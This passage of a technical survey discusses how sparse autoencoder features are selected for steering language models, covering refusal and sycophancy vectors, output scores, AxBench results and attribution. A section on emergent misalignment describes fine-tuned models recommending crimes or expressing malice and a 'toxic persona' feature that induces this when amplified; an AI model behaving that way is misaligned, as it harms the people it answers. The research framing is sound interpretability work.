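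If negative weights aren't allowed, other features can take the place of such features. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that fires strongly on the negative prompts and another, with a cosine of −0.82 to it, that rarely fires on either kind. Moving away from the first is much the same as moving towards the second. If the target were exactly the negative of the first feature's direction, the second would explain 67% of it with a positive weight, and one would conclude that the vector is about something that hardly occurs in the data. Allowing negative weights makes the right description possible, but the two descriptions remain close. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the better one may depend on which activation the vector is added to.

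Their remedy is to encode the positive and negative activations first and subtract afterwards. The constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i (\mu_{i+} - \mu_{i-})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \text{error}$$

where $\mu_{i+}$ and $\mu_{i-}$ are feature $i$'s average values on positives and negatives. The weight of each feature is its difference in mean activation, which is also a common separation score. Every input to the encoder is a normal activation, and negative weights arise by themselves. The drawback is the error term, which combines what the SAE failed to rebuild in both classes.

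Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, used nearly this method at about the same time. They decomposed the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They ranked features by the absolute difference in mean activation, kept the top $k$ and refitted the weights by least squares. With an SAE trained on conversations, the top three features made sense. Two with positive weights fired at the end of harmful requests, and one with a negative weight fired at the end of harmless requests.

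A second SAE, of the same size but trained on web text, did far worse. It needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature of the conversation SAE. This gap barely showed in general measures of quality, since the two SAEs explained 75% and 81% of the variance on conversations. Requests that a chatbot should refuse are rare on the web, so a feature for them would have done little to reduce the web SAE's training loss. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE of each kind on a small model, but the gap is large enough that a poor fit is reason to suspect the SAE's training data before concluding that the model has no simple representation of the concept.

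Gradient pursuit has produced both good and bad fits. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies it to a refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini, taken from the weights of a copy edited not to refuse. Two features that fire around refusals and apologies rebuilt the vector fairly well. The best evidence for these features is that two other methods picked the same pair. These were the difference between average encodings and FISTA, an optimisation method that adjusts all the weights together instead of adding features one by one. This agreement makes a greedy mistake like the one with ballparks unlikely.

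The post also reports that three features came closest to the vector, closer than four. That can't happen with the best weights, because a fourth feature can always be given a weight of zero. The cause may be the approximate weights of gradient pursuit or the way the distance was measured. The fit was weaker for sycophancy. One of the three features fired on answers, some of them wrong, another on repeated phrases, and the last on the format of multiple-choice questions, which may reflect the prompts more than sycophancy. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, no small group of features reproduced the vector's effect, and the post warns that the good results may not be robust.

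Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, give the strongest positive answer to Mayne and colleagues' doubts. They worked with LLaVA-Next, a language model that also takes images, and computed mean differences between random pairs of image classes. To rebuild each difference vector, they let the weights take either sign and chose all the features together, by gradient descent on a score that rewards a high cosine with the target and penalises the number of features. Fewer than 100 of about 32,000 features gave a good approximation. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, so the fit isn't just due to the number of directions available. Features with positive weights fired on images of the class the vector points towards, and features with negative weights fired on images of the other class.

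Image classes are probably an easy case, because the labels are clean and the classes look different from each other. The prompts used to make a vector for corrigibility also share a format and a subject, so the features that rebuild the vector have to capture the format and subject as well.

Other researchers have changed the target or the vector instead. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) passes the activations through an SAE before computing the concept vector, in the hope that the part the SAE fails to rebuild is mostly noise. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) starts from the original mean difference, subtracts features whose descriptions seem irrelevant to the concept, and adds others whose descriptions seem relevant. This is more cautious because anything the SAE can't represent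 stays in the vector. But the refined vector is no longer meant to match the original closely, so it has to be judged by its effect on the model's output.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small new SAE on the steering vectors themselves, so these vectors are normal inputs for it. The new SAE has no decoder offset that could distort the result. The weights are still non-negative, but the SAE can learn separate directions for opposite changes. However, someone still has to work out what each direction means, and the directions don't show which features of an existing SAE represent the concept.

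Morise greedily adds one feature at a time and solves for all the weights again, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but it replaces the squared error with an objective designed to bring the firing rates of all features close to those on the target texts. Two vectors at the same distance from the mean difference can change these rates very differently, because a small shift matters most for features that are close to firing. Morise also excludes any feature that would move the firing rates too far from those on general text. It predicts the rates with a simplified formula, which is less direct than measuring a distance.

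### A good fit and selective firing are different things

The decoder directions of a group of features determine how well it rebuilds the baseball activations, but Zhang and colleagues judge a match only by where the features fire. A feature can therefore fit the mean difference very well and still be a poor match by their standard.

Take the three features from the dataset with 50 baseball texts. A fires on 30% of them and on nothing else, B on 96% but also on 20% of the other texts, and C on 70% and on 2% of the others. Suppose each has a value of 10 whenever it fires, and add a feature D that fires on every baseball text and nothing else, but only with a value of 0.5. If the four directions are perpendicular and nothing else differs between the two classes, their contributions to the mean difference are:

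| Feature | Difference in mean activation | Share of the mean difference explained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 8% |
| B | 7.6 | 51% |
| C | 6.8 | 41% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Matching pursuit picks B first because baseball texts contain a lot of what B adds, although four out of five of B's firings are on texts about something else. Cricket texts contain it too, but that reduces B's weight by only a fifth. D is a perfect detector of baseball texts, but matching pursuit picks it last because it adds so little when it fires. D is therefore the better feature for finding baseball texts, while B is the better starting point for learning what makes up most of the difference between baseball texts and others.

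Refitting the weights can widen the gap, because the fitted weights may be unrelated to the values the encoder produces. In Bal's toy model, two decoder directions matched their concepts almost perfectly, so matching pursuit would have chosen both, but the features never fired on those concepts. The scoring step of Bhalla and colleagues is a simple safeguard. It encodes held-out baseball activations as usual, keeps only the chosen features, decodes them using the encoder's own values, and measures how much of the target is recovered. A feature that never fires on baseball then contributes nothing. The test can't detect whether a feature also fires on cricket, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured separately on negative examples.

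## How are features chosen by their effect on the model's output?

A feature can fire reliably on baseball texts, or reconstruct their activations well, without making the model write about baseball. Someone who wants to steer a model therefore needs to check each candidate's effect on the output. They can measure this directly by turning up each feature, or estimate it from gradients, which takes less compute.

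### Firing on a word and producing it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features from Gemma 2 models. One, in layer 8, fires strongly on the word "primary". Turning it up on the prompt "She saw a" had no steering effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair". At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it repeated "hair".

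The difference between early features and features close to the output makes sense because a language model predicts the next token. To do so, it has to keep track of the word it has just read. An early feature that records "primary" helps it predict "school", and one that fires on "baseball" might make it write "cap" or "game". A feature close to the output can directly make a particular next word more likely.

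Such mismatches seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent describe both what features fire on and what they promote. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which both were reliable. The paper illustrates this with a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely".

### Input and output scores

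Arad and colleagues score features for both roles, starting from a list of words for each feature. They get the list from the logit lens. In its last step, a language model normalises the final activation vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from earlier in the model, in this case the decoder direction:

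$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LN is the normalisation. $L_i$ is the list of the 20 tokens with the highest logits. These are roughly the words the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged.

The input score measures how often the feature fires on the words in its own list:

1. Collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly.
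2. In each sentence, find the token with the highest activation.
3. Compute $S_{\text{in}}$, the share of these tokens that are in $L_i$.

The output score measures whether turning up the feature makes one of those words likely:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the probability and rank of every possible next token.
2. Run it again with the feature's value raised by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt.
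3. For each run, take the best-ranked token in $L_i$, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the first result from the second: $S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$.

A token's rank hardly affects the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the weight $1 - r/|V|$ is 0.999996 at rank 1 and still 0.996 at rank 1,000. A token at rank $r$ can't have a probability above $1/r$, so the weight falls noticeably only for tokens with tiny probabilities. An output score of 0.1 requires a token in the top ten, where the weight is at least 0.99996. On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{before}}$ is usually close to zero, so the output score is nearly the probability of the feature's best word after the intervention.

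The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

The input score doesn't measure how well a feature detects a concept. A feature that fires on "pitcher", "inning" and "shortstop" could detect baseball very well, but its input score is zero if its decoder direction promotes other words. The output score also misses some effects. If a feature makes the model's writing gloomier without making any word on its list likely right after "In my experience,", it scores close to zero.

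### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B (2,600 features) and Gemma-2-9B (4,200 features). In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern is reversed. In between, both scores are low. The scores may be least informative in these middle layers, because a feature for an abstract concept need not fire on or promote a particular list of words.

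Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. When Arad and colleagues steered with some of these features, the model tended to write words that accompany the main word on the feature's list. For example, a feature for "contact" in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Its output score was fairly high, at 0.22, partly because "lenses" was also on its list. A high output score can therefore come from a word that often follows the concept's name but has little to do with the concept.

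*Look Before You Steer* (2026) adds up the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary, rather than using word lists, and discards features whose total is below 0.01. This detects features that promote unexpected words, but it doesn't check whether those words are related to the concept.

The same work found that deeper features need more strength to steer. In a 9B model, 2.7% of features in layer 20 needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers. The difference may be because they scaled the intervention to the largest feature value on the prompt, which can differ a lot between layers. Features still need to be tested, whatever their depth.

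### Using the same words to select and to measure

To test whether high output scores predict good steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens each and counted the generated tokens that were on the feature's list. Without filtering the features, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 such tokens per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size brought no such improvement. Layer depth accounts for part of the gain, since keeping only features from later layers raised the average to about 0.8.

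This test is close to circular. The output score is high if turning up the feature makes a word from $L_i$ likely as the next token, and the test counts words from $L_i$ among the next 20 tokens. Neither uses a description of the concept. If the logit lens list for a baseball feature contained only unrelated words, the feature could still do well on both measures if turning it up made the model produce those words.

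The choice of steering strength also depends on the list. For each feature, Arad and colleagues picked the strength with the best ratio of listed words to perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another model. They excluded strengths that produced more than three listed words per text, because these tend to make the model repeat itself. If a feature works through words outside its list, this rule has no basis for choosing a strength. In their examples, three features with output scores of zero all received a factor of 0.2, the weakest available. Such a feature may look useless because the test barely amplified it.

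### Steering on AxBench

A fairer test needs a definition of the concept that doesn't depend on the word list. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions of 500 concepts for each layer tested. The descriptions come from a public catalogue of SAE features, so every concept has a corresponding feature. The model has to follow ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, while a steering method pushes it towards the concept.

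A language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but if any rating is 0, the score is 0. A response that repeats "baseball" and gets 0 for fluency therefore scores 0, however clearly it expresses the concept. Each concept comes with ten instructions. Five are used to choose among 14 steering strengths, and the other five to measure the result.

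SAEs did poorly in the original results from early 2025. Averaged over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored 0.165. Adding the mean difference between positive and negative examples scored 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing a different feature for each concept, the one with the highest AUROC on 144 labelled examples. This made detection much better, raising the average AUROC on new examples from 0.695 to 0.917. But it didn't improve steering, where the average score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

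Liu and colleagues, who compared four selection rules and got mixed results, also conclude that the features with the highest activation statistics aren't the best set for steering. They found that features whose directions resemble a probe's can steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. Part of the reason may be feature splitting, which leaves useful features further down the ranking.

### How much of the AxBench gain comes from filtering

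Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and removed features with low output scores:

| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
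| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They correctly describe the bottom row as a two- to threefold improvement on the original AxBench scores, but part of that improvement came from the new set-up, before any filtering. At layer 20, the set-up added 0.102 and the filter 0.253, or 71% of the gain. At layer 31, the set-up added 0.247 and the filter only 0.083, or 25%. Filtering alone multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

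Several changes in the set-up could have raised the scores. Arad and colleagues sampled their own instructions, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and chose steering strengths with the word lists. They also averaged each rating over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response. Averaging first can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both responses score 0 under AxBench's method, but the averaged ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which give a score of 1.2.

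This also makes comparisons with other methods unreliable. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues rank the filtered SAE features above ReFT-r1, a trained steering method, based on its score of 0.401 in the original AxBench results. They didn't rerun ReFT-r1 in their own set-up, where even unfiltered SAE features scored 2.8 times as high as in the original results.

Each AxBench concept comes with a single feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filter can therefore raise the average without improving any concept's score. At layer 20, the concepts that pass the strictest filter average 0.546, compared with 0.293 for all concepts. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts pass, but if a fifth did, the rest would average about 0.23. The dip from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rises also suggests that the averages are noisy.

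The filtered result therefore shows that the output score helps predict which features steer well, but not that it finds a better feature for a given concept. If the only baseball feature has an output score of 0.001, it will probably steer poorly, and the filter doesn't provide a replacement. To use the score for selection, we need several baseball features whose output scores we can compare, such as those with the best separation scores.

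### Does a clear description mean better steering?

Many people choose features by reading their descriptions, assuming that a feature with a clear meaning will also steer well. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features. The SAEs covered three language models, five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

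A language model described each feature from examples of it firing, then used the description to predict which of 14 new passages the feature would fire in. An SAE's interpretability score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 100 features. Its steering score is the average over 100 features in a test modelled on AxBench.

The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero at an L0 of 160 or more.

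These correlations compare whole SAEs. For individual features, a clear description is a poor reason to expect good steering. In another experiment from the same study, steering with only the most interpretable 10% of features lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. One feature for the symbol "pi" had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero.

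Wang and colleagues propose a different score, the change in token confidence. It measures how much turning up a feature changes the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{after}} - C_k^{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest probability. They use $k = 1$, so $C_1$ depends only on the top token's probability. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so $\Delta C_1$ is −1.39. They look for features with extreme positive or negative values of $\Delta C_1$, because some useful features make the model more certain and others less certain.

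The average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the new score improves on the output score by 52.52%. That number is the average difference between the two scores' percentage gains over the unselected features. Measured against the output score itself, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The new score did better than the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE type.

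Even these gains may be overestimated. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of features with extreme scores, some with only one to five features, measured how well each subset steered the model, and kept the best. The average of a small subset varies a lot, so the best of several would look good even if the ranking were random. They used subsets of the same size for the output score, but they describe searching for the best subset only for their own score. A fair test would choose the subset using some concepts and measure its steering on others.

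After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering dropped to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Like the output score, the change in token confidence doesn't depend on the concept. A feature that makes the model certain to write a comma could pass, so the score is only useful for narrowing down candidates that already have some connection to baseball.

### Estimating effects from gradients

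Computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature on the hardware that Arad and colleagues used, or about 27 hours for an SAE with 16,384 features. Attribution estimates the effects of all the features at once.

First one chooses a number $m$ that measures the output, such as the log-probability of "baseball" minus that of "cricket" as the next word. Removing feature $i$ takes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ out of the activation, so its true effect is

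$$m(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) - m(\mathbf{x}) \approx -f_i\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla m(\mathbf{x})$$

A single backward pass, as in training, computes the gradient $\nabla m$, which gives the slope of $m$ in every direction of activation space. Finding the slope along each feature's direction then takes only one dot product. If that slope is 0.3 and the feature's value is 5, removing the feature should lower $m$ by about 1.5.

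A baseball feature is usually inactive on a neutral prompt, so removing it has no effect. One can instead use $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla m$ on its own, which estimates how much $m$ rises per unit increase in the feature's activation.

Marks and colleagues popularised this approach for SAEs in "Sparse feature circuits", where they used it to find networks of features that together produce a behaviour. Its weakness is that the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of a large change. Suppose $m$ rises steadily from 0 to 4 as a feature goes from 0 to 4 and then stays flat. If the feature's value is 10, the slope is zero and so is the estimate, although removing the feature would lower $m$ by 4. *SAGE* (2024) describes a remedy called integrated gradients, which Marks and colleagues also used. It averages the slope at several points between zero and the feature's value. Here the average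 slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by 10 gives the correct effect of 4.

Early evidence on the accuracy of these estimates was discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between parts of a language model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as the true effects. However, the tests didn't involve SAE features.

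*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports much better results for SAE features. They tested four pairs of model and SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When removing a feature changed the log-probability of the answer, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the relation between a feature's activation and the output was right in only 17–35%. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, which may be why it does worse than chance.

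In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the data, but groups of features selected by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than groups selected by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

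They also prove that activation statistics can't settle the question in general. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the output for activation $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between the activations in the dataset. Now imagine a second model with the output

$$F_{\zeta}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$$

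where $\mathbf{x}_1$ is one of the activations in the dataset. The added term is zero for every activation in the dataset, so both models produce the same data, and every correlation, mean difference and probe is the same for both. But adding a steering vector $\mathbf{u}$ changes the second model's output by an extra $\boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot \mathbf{u}$. Unless $\mathbf{u}$ is a combination of differences in the data, this extra term can have any size and either sign.

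In their evaluation, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions covered by the data, partly because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which cover at most ten of several thousand dimensions. A larger dataset would cover more dimensions and leave less of the vector outside them. Still, the proof helps explain how choosing features by AUROC could improve detection so much on AxBench without improving steering.

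Attribution needs more care when predicting a feature's effect on features in a later layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that removing a feature usually changes which features the next layer's Top-K SAE selects. The standard estimate doesn't account for these changes. When a feature was removed completely, its error was 0.842, compared with 0.050 for a corrected version that predicts which features enter and leave the selection. Both versions were accurate for small changes, such as scaling a feature to 90% of its value. A gradient estimate therefore most needs to be checked against the real intervention when steering is strong.

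### When steering works through a single word

Even a large, well-measured effect on the output doesn't prove that a feature represents baseball. The feature may only make the word "baseball" likely. The model will then probably write that word, and because its output becomes part of its input, it will continue with pitchers and home runs even if the feature has no further effect.

In AxBench, a fluent answer about baseball gets the same ratings whether the feature shifted the model's topic or only inserted the name of the sport. With attribution, the problem starts earlier, because $m$ is often the log-probability of one chosen word. A feature for words that start with "base" could have a large effect on it. The problem is worse for abstract concepts such as reasoning, where a few typical phrases can be mistaken for the concept itself.

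One way to test whether a feature affects more than a single word is to steer with it while preventing the model from writing the words on the feature's list. If the model still writes about innings and pitchers, the feature probably does. The tokens on which a feature fires provide separate evidence. The "hair" feature steers well, but none of the tokens on which it fired most strongly were on its list of hair words. It may fire just before the model writes "hair", which would make it useful for producing the word but unreliable for finding texts that mention hair.

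A feature's failure to steer the model is equally weak evidence against it. The "primary" feature is working correctly when it helps the model predict "school". A low output score is no reason to reject a feature that will be used to find baseball texts.

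## How are several criteria combined into one choice?

A feature can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so many selection methods use several criteria. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the criteria. In the dataset with 50 baseball texts and 950 others, the three baseball features A, B and C have F1 scores of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.67. Suppose their output scores, which measure whether turning up a feature makes its own words likely, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.0004.

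- Ranking by F1 alone picks C.
- Dropping features with an output score below 0.001 and then ranking by F1 picks A.
- Keeping only the feature with the best F1 and then applying the same cut-off leaves nothing, because C fails it.
- Averaging the two scores picks B, with 0.42 against 0.34 for C and 0.33 for A.

Applying two fixed cut-offs gives the same result in either order, but the order matters if one step keeps the best 50 features, because those 50 depend on which features earlier steps removed.

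Researchers combine criteria in five main ways:

| Way of combining | Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Successive filters | Drop the features that fail one test, then apply the next test to the rest | Early tests rarely drop a good feature |
| Intersection | Keep features that rank highly on both scores | A high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other |
| Average | Add the scores and rank by the sum | A high score on one can make up for a low score on the other |
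| Joint fit | Fit one sparse model to all features and keep those with non-zero weights | A feature's value depends on what the other features already contribute |
| Neighbours | Take top-ranked features and add others with similar decoder directions | Similar directions have similar effects |

### From forum tags to 50 features

Jørgensen and Hansen use successive filters to match features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags on a Stack Exchange forum. For each forum, they take these steps:

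1. Compute the calibrated F1 of every pair of feature and tag.
2. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Drop features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 remaining pairs with the highest calibrated F1.

The 50-post minimum makes the F1 scores more reliable, and it may also remove obscure topics that the SAE was unlikely to learn a feature for. The cut-off for the output score was chosen from the distribution of scores so that only a small share of features passed.

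These steps produce a list of well-matched pairs of features and tags, not the best feature for each tag. The tag "baseball" could appear several times on the list or not at all. Someone looking for a baseball feature would consider only the pairs with that tag, apply the output-score filter and take the feature with the highest F1.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested the selected pairs on AxBench, using very sparse SAEs (an L0 of about 10) with 131,072 features in layers 17 and 32. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions. They repeatedly chose the best strength on 15 of the instructions and scored it on the other five. In one successful case, they amplified a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and added a warning about drinking too much.

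The scores varied between the eleven forums, but they were generally better than the original AxBench scores for SAEs. For several of the forums, steering with their tags scored about as high as the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Prompting still had the best overall scores, but SAE steering scored nearly as high on the concept rating alone, which ignores fluency and whether the model followed the instruction.

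They also tested 100 random features, using the descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, as the concepts. These features scored about as low as in the original benchmark, so the new testing procedure probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Leaving out the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Arad and colleagues that the inputs on which a feature fires provide little evidence of how well it steers. But their input score uses the feature's own word list, not posts that people have tagged with a topic, so the calibrated F1 could still be a useful guide to steering.

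### Did the choice of labels make the test easier?

AxBench fixes its concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen test the 50 pairs that match best. Suppose a forum has 400 tags with enough posts. For 60 of them the SAE has a well-matched feature that scores 1.2 on AxBench, and for the other 340 the best feature scores 0.2. With the same SAE and selection score, the top 50 pairs would average 1.2, but all 400 tags would average 0.35.

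The tags are probably also easier concepts than Neuronpedia's descriptions, because prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and didn't rerun LoRA with the tags. LoRA might well have improved too, so the tie is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

Easier labels don't seem to fully explain why the selected features steered better. In another comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen used Neuronpedia's descriptions for both random features and those their pipeline had selected, and the selected ones still steered better. This is the best evidence that the pipeline finds better features, although features that match a common tag may also have simpler descriptions. The judge also underrated some outputs. When the feature for "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave it no credit for the concept.

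When Wu and colleagues kept the AxBench concepts fixed and chose the feature with the highest AUROC for each, steering didn't improve. The two studies used different scores as well as different lists, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Still, the safest reading is that SAEs contain many features that steer well, but not necessarily one for the concept someone needs. One could test this by fixing the concept tags first, picking a feature for each, and counting any tag without an acceptable feature as a failure.

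The pipeline's success may also depend on the model or its SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with published SAEs and couldn't steer the model well.

### Finding the features behind a change in behaviour

Successive filters can also work without labelled examples of a concept. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, can start to recommend crimes or express malice in unrelated conversations. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the features responsible in GPT-4o.

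"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" first ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 prompts increased after fine-tuning. To get one stable ranking, it averaged the increase over nine models fine-tuned on different sets of obviously wrong answers. It kept the top 1,000 features and turned up each one in the original model at a fixed strength. For the features that produced the most misaligned answers, it then adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features remained, and turning them down in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

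The researchers worked out what the ten features represented only after this, by reading the texts on which each one fired most strongly. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot play such a character. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

The ten features ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by activation increase. Keeping only the top ten in the first filter would have retained just one of them, the toxic persona feature, and keeping the top 100 would have retained four. Activation increase was thus good enough to narrow 2.1 million features down to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to which of those mattered most.

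Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one they had fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They also added a filter, choosing about 30 candidates per model from the 200 features with the largest shifts in either direction, mostly by reading the features' descriptions for themes such as manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

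About a fifth of the candidate features made an aligned model misaligned when turned up. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The size of a feature's activation shift again didn't predict how well the feature steered the model.

To check whether reading the descriptions had helped, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same top 200 in three of the models. At the best strength for each feature, the average rate of misaligned answers was:

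| Model | Features chosen by description | Random features from the same 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Vetter and colleagues tried extra steering strengths for promising features, which may have widened the gap a little, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The result doesn't contradict the finding that features with clear descriptions often steer poorly, because they used the descriptions to judge whether a feature was relevant, not how clear its meaning was.

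Steering a feature up and steering it down need separate tests, because in Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that best induced misalignment didn't reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models.

### Requiring two scores at once

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, propose Steering Target Atoms (STA), which keeps the intersection of two rankings. They give a model questions with a safe and an unsafe answer to each and average every feature's activation over the tokens of the answer. STA keeps feature $j$ if its difference in mean activation between safe and unsafe answers (the amplitude difference, $\Delta a_j$) and its difference in firing frequency ($\Delta f_j$) both reach a cut-off:

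$$\Delta a_j \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta f_j \ge \beta$$

The steering vector is the sum of the selected decoder directions, each weighted by $\Delta a_j$. The published formula also adds the decoder's constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which would cancel out in the difference between two rebuilt activations.

The frequency condition guards against features that have a large mean difference only because of a few extreme values. The amplitude condition guards against features that fire on many more safe answers than unsafe ones, but very weakly. Requiring both conditions can also drop useful features. For example, if a feature fires on every answer, with an average activation of 8 on safe answers and 2 on unsafe ones, its frequency difference is zero and STA rejects it.

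STA's main experiments used loose cut-offs, each set at the value reached by the top 35% of features. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 12% of features would pass both cut-offs, and if they were identical, 35% would. STA therefore doesn't necessarily produce a list short enough to read through.

This table compares STA with adding the plain mean difference between safe and unsafe activations, using vectors of the same length. Safety is the average success rate on two tests of resistance to harmful output, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems:

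| Model | Safety: unsteered | Safety: mean difference | Safety: STA | GSM8K: unsteered | GSM8K: mean difference | GSM8K: STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
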